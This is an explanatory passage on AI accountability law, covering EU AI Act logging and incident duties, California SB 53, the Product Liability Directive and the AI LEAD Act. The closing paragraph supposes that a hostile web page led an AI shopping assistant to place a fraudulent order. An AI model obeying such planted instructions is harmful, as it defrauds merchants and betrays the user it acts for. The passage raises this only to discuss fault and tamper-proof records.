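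The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and the companies that supply or use them to keep the logs for at least six months. The Act leaves the contents of most logs fairly open, but it is more specific about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. Their logs must record when the system was used, which database it searched, what input produced a match, and which people checked the result. This list doesn't include an identifier for the running copy of the system.

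These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a July amendment postponed them. Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems built into products. The stand-alone category includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. An ordinary shopping assistant would probably fall outside it.

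**Reporting incidents.** The AI Act will also require suppliers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. Suppliers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate reporting duty. In California, SB 53 gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers must include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved their internal use of a model, but they don't have to identify the instance involved. The California definition mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so the merchant's fraudulent order wouldn't qualify.

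**Paying for harm.** The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if the company refuses. An injured person may therefore succeed even without a complete technical record. But the directive compensates individuals for injuries, damaged property and lost data, so it does not cover the merchant's business loss.

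US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would let people bring federal product liability claims against developers of AI systems, and in some cases against deployers. A claimant would have to connect the harm to a particular product, which is less demanding than connecting it to a particular instance, because many instances can be copies of the same product.

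Under a section of state law reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the harm wasn't foreseeable, or present evidence that someone else was at fault.

This gives deployers a reason of their own to keep instance records. If a hostile web page caused the assistant to place the fraudulent order, the deployer could use that session's conversation record to argue that the attacker bears much of the fault. The merchant might reasonably suspect the deployer of adding the hostile text afterwards. A record signed by protected hardware at the time of the order would be much harder to dismiss.
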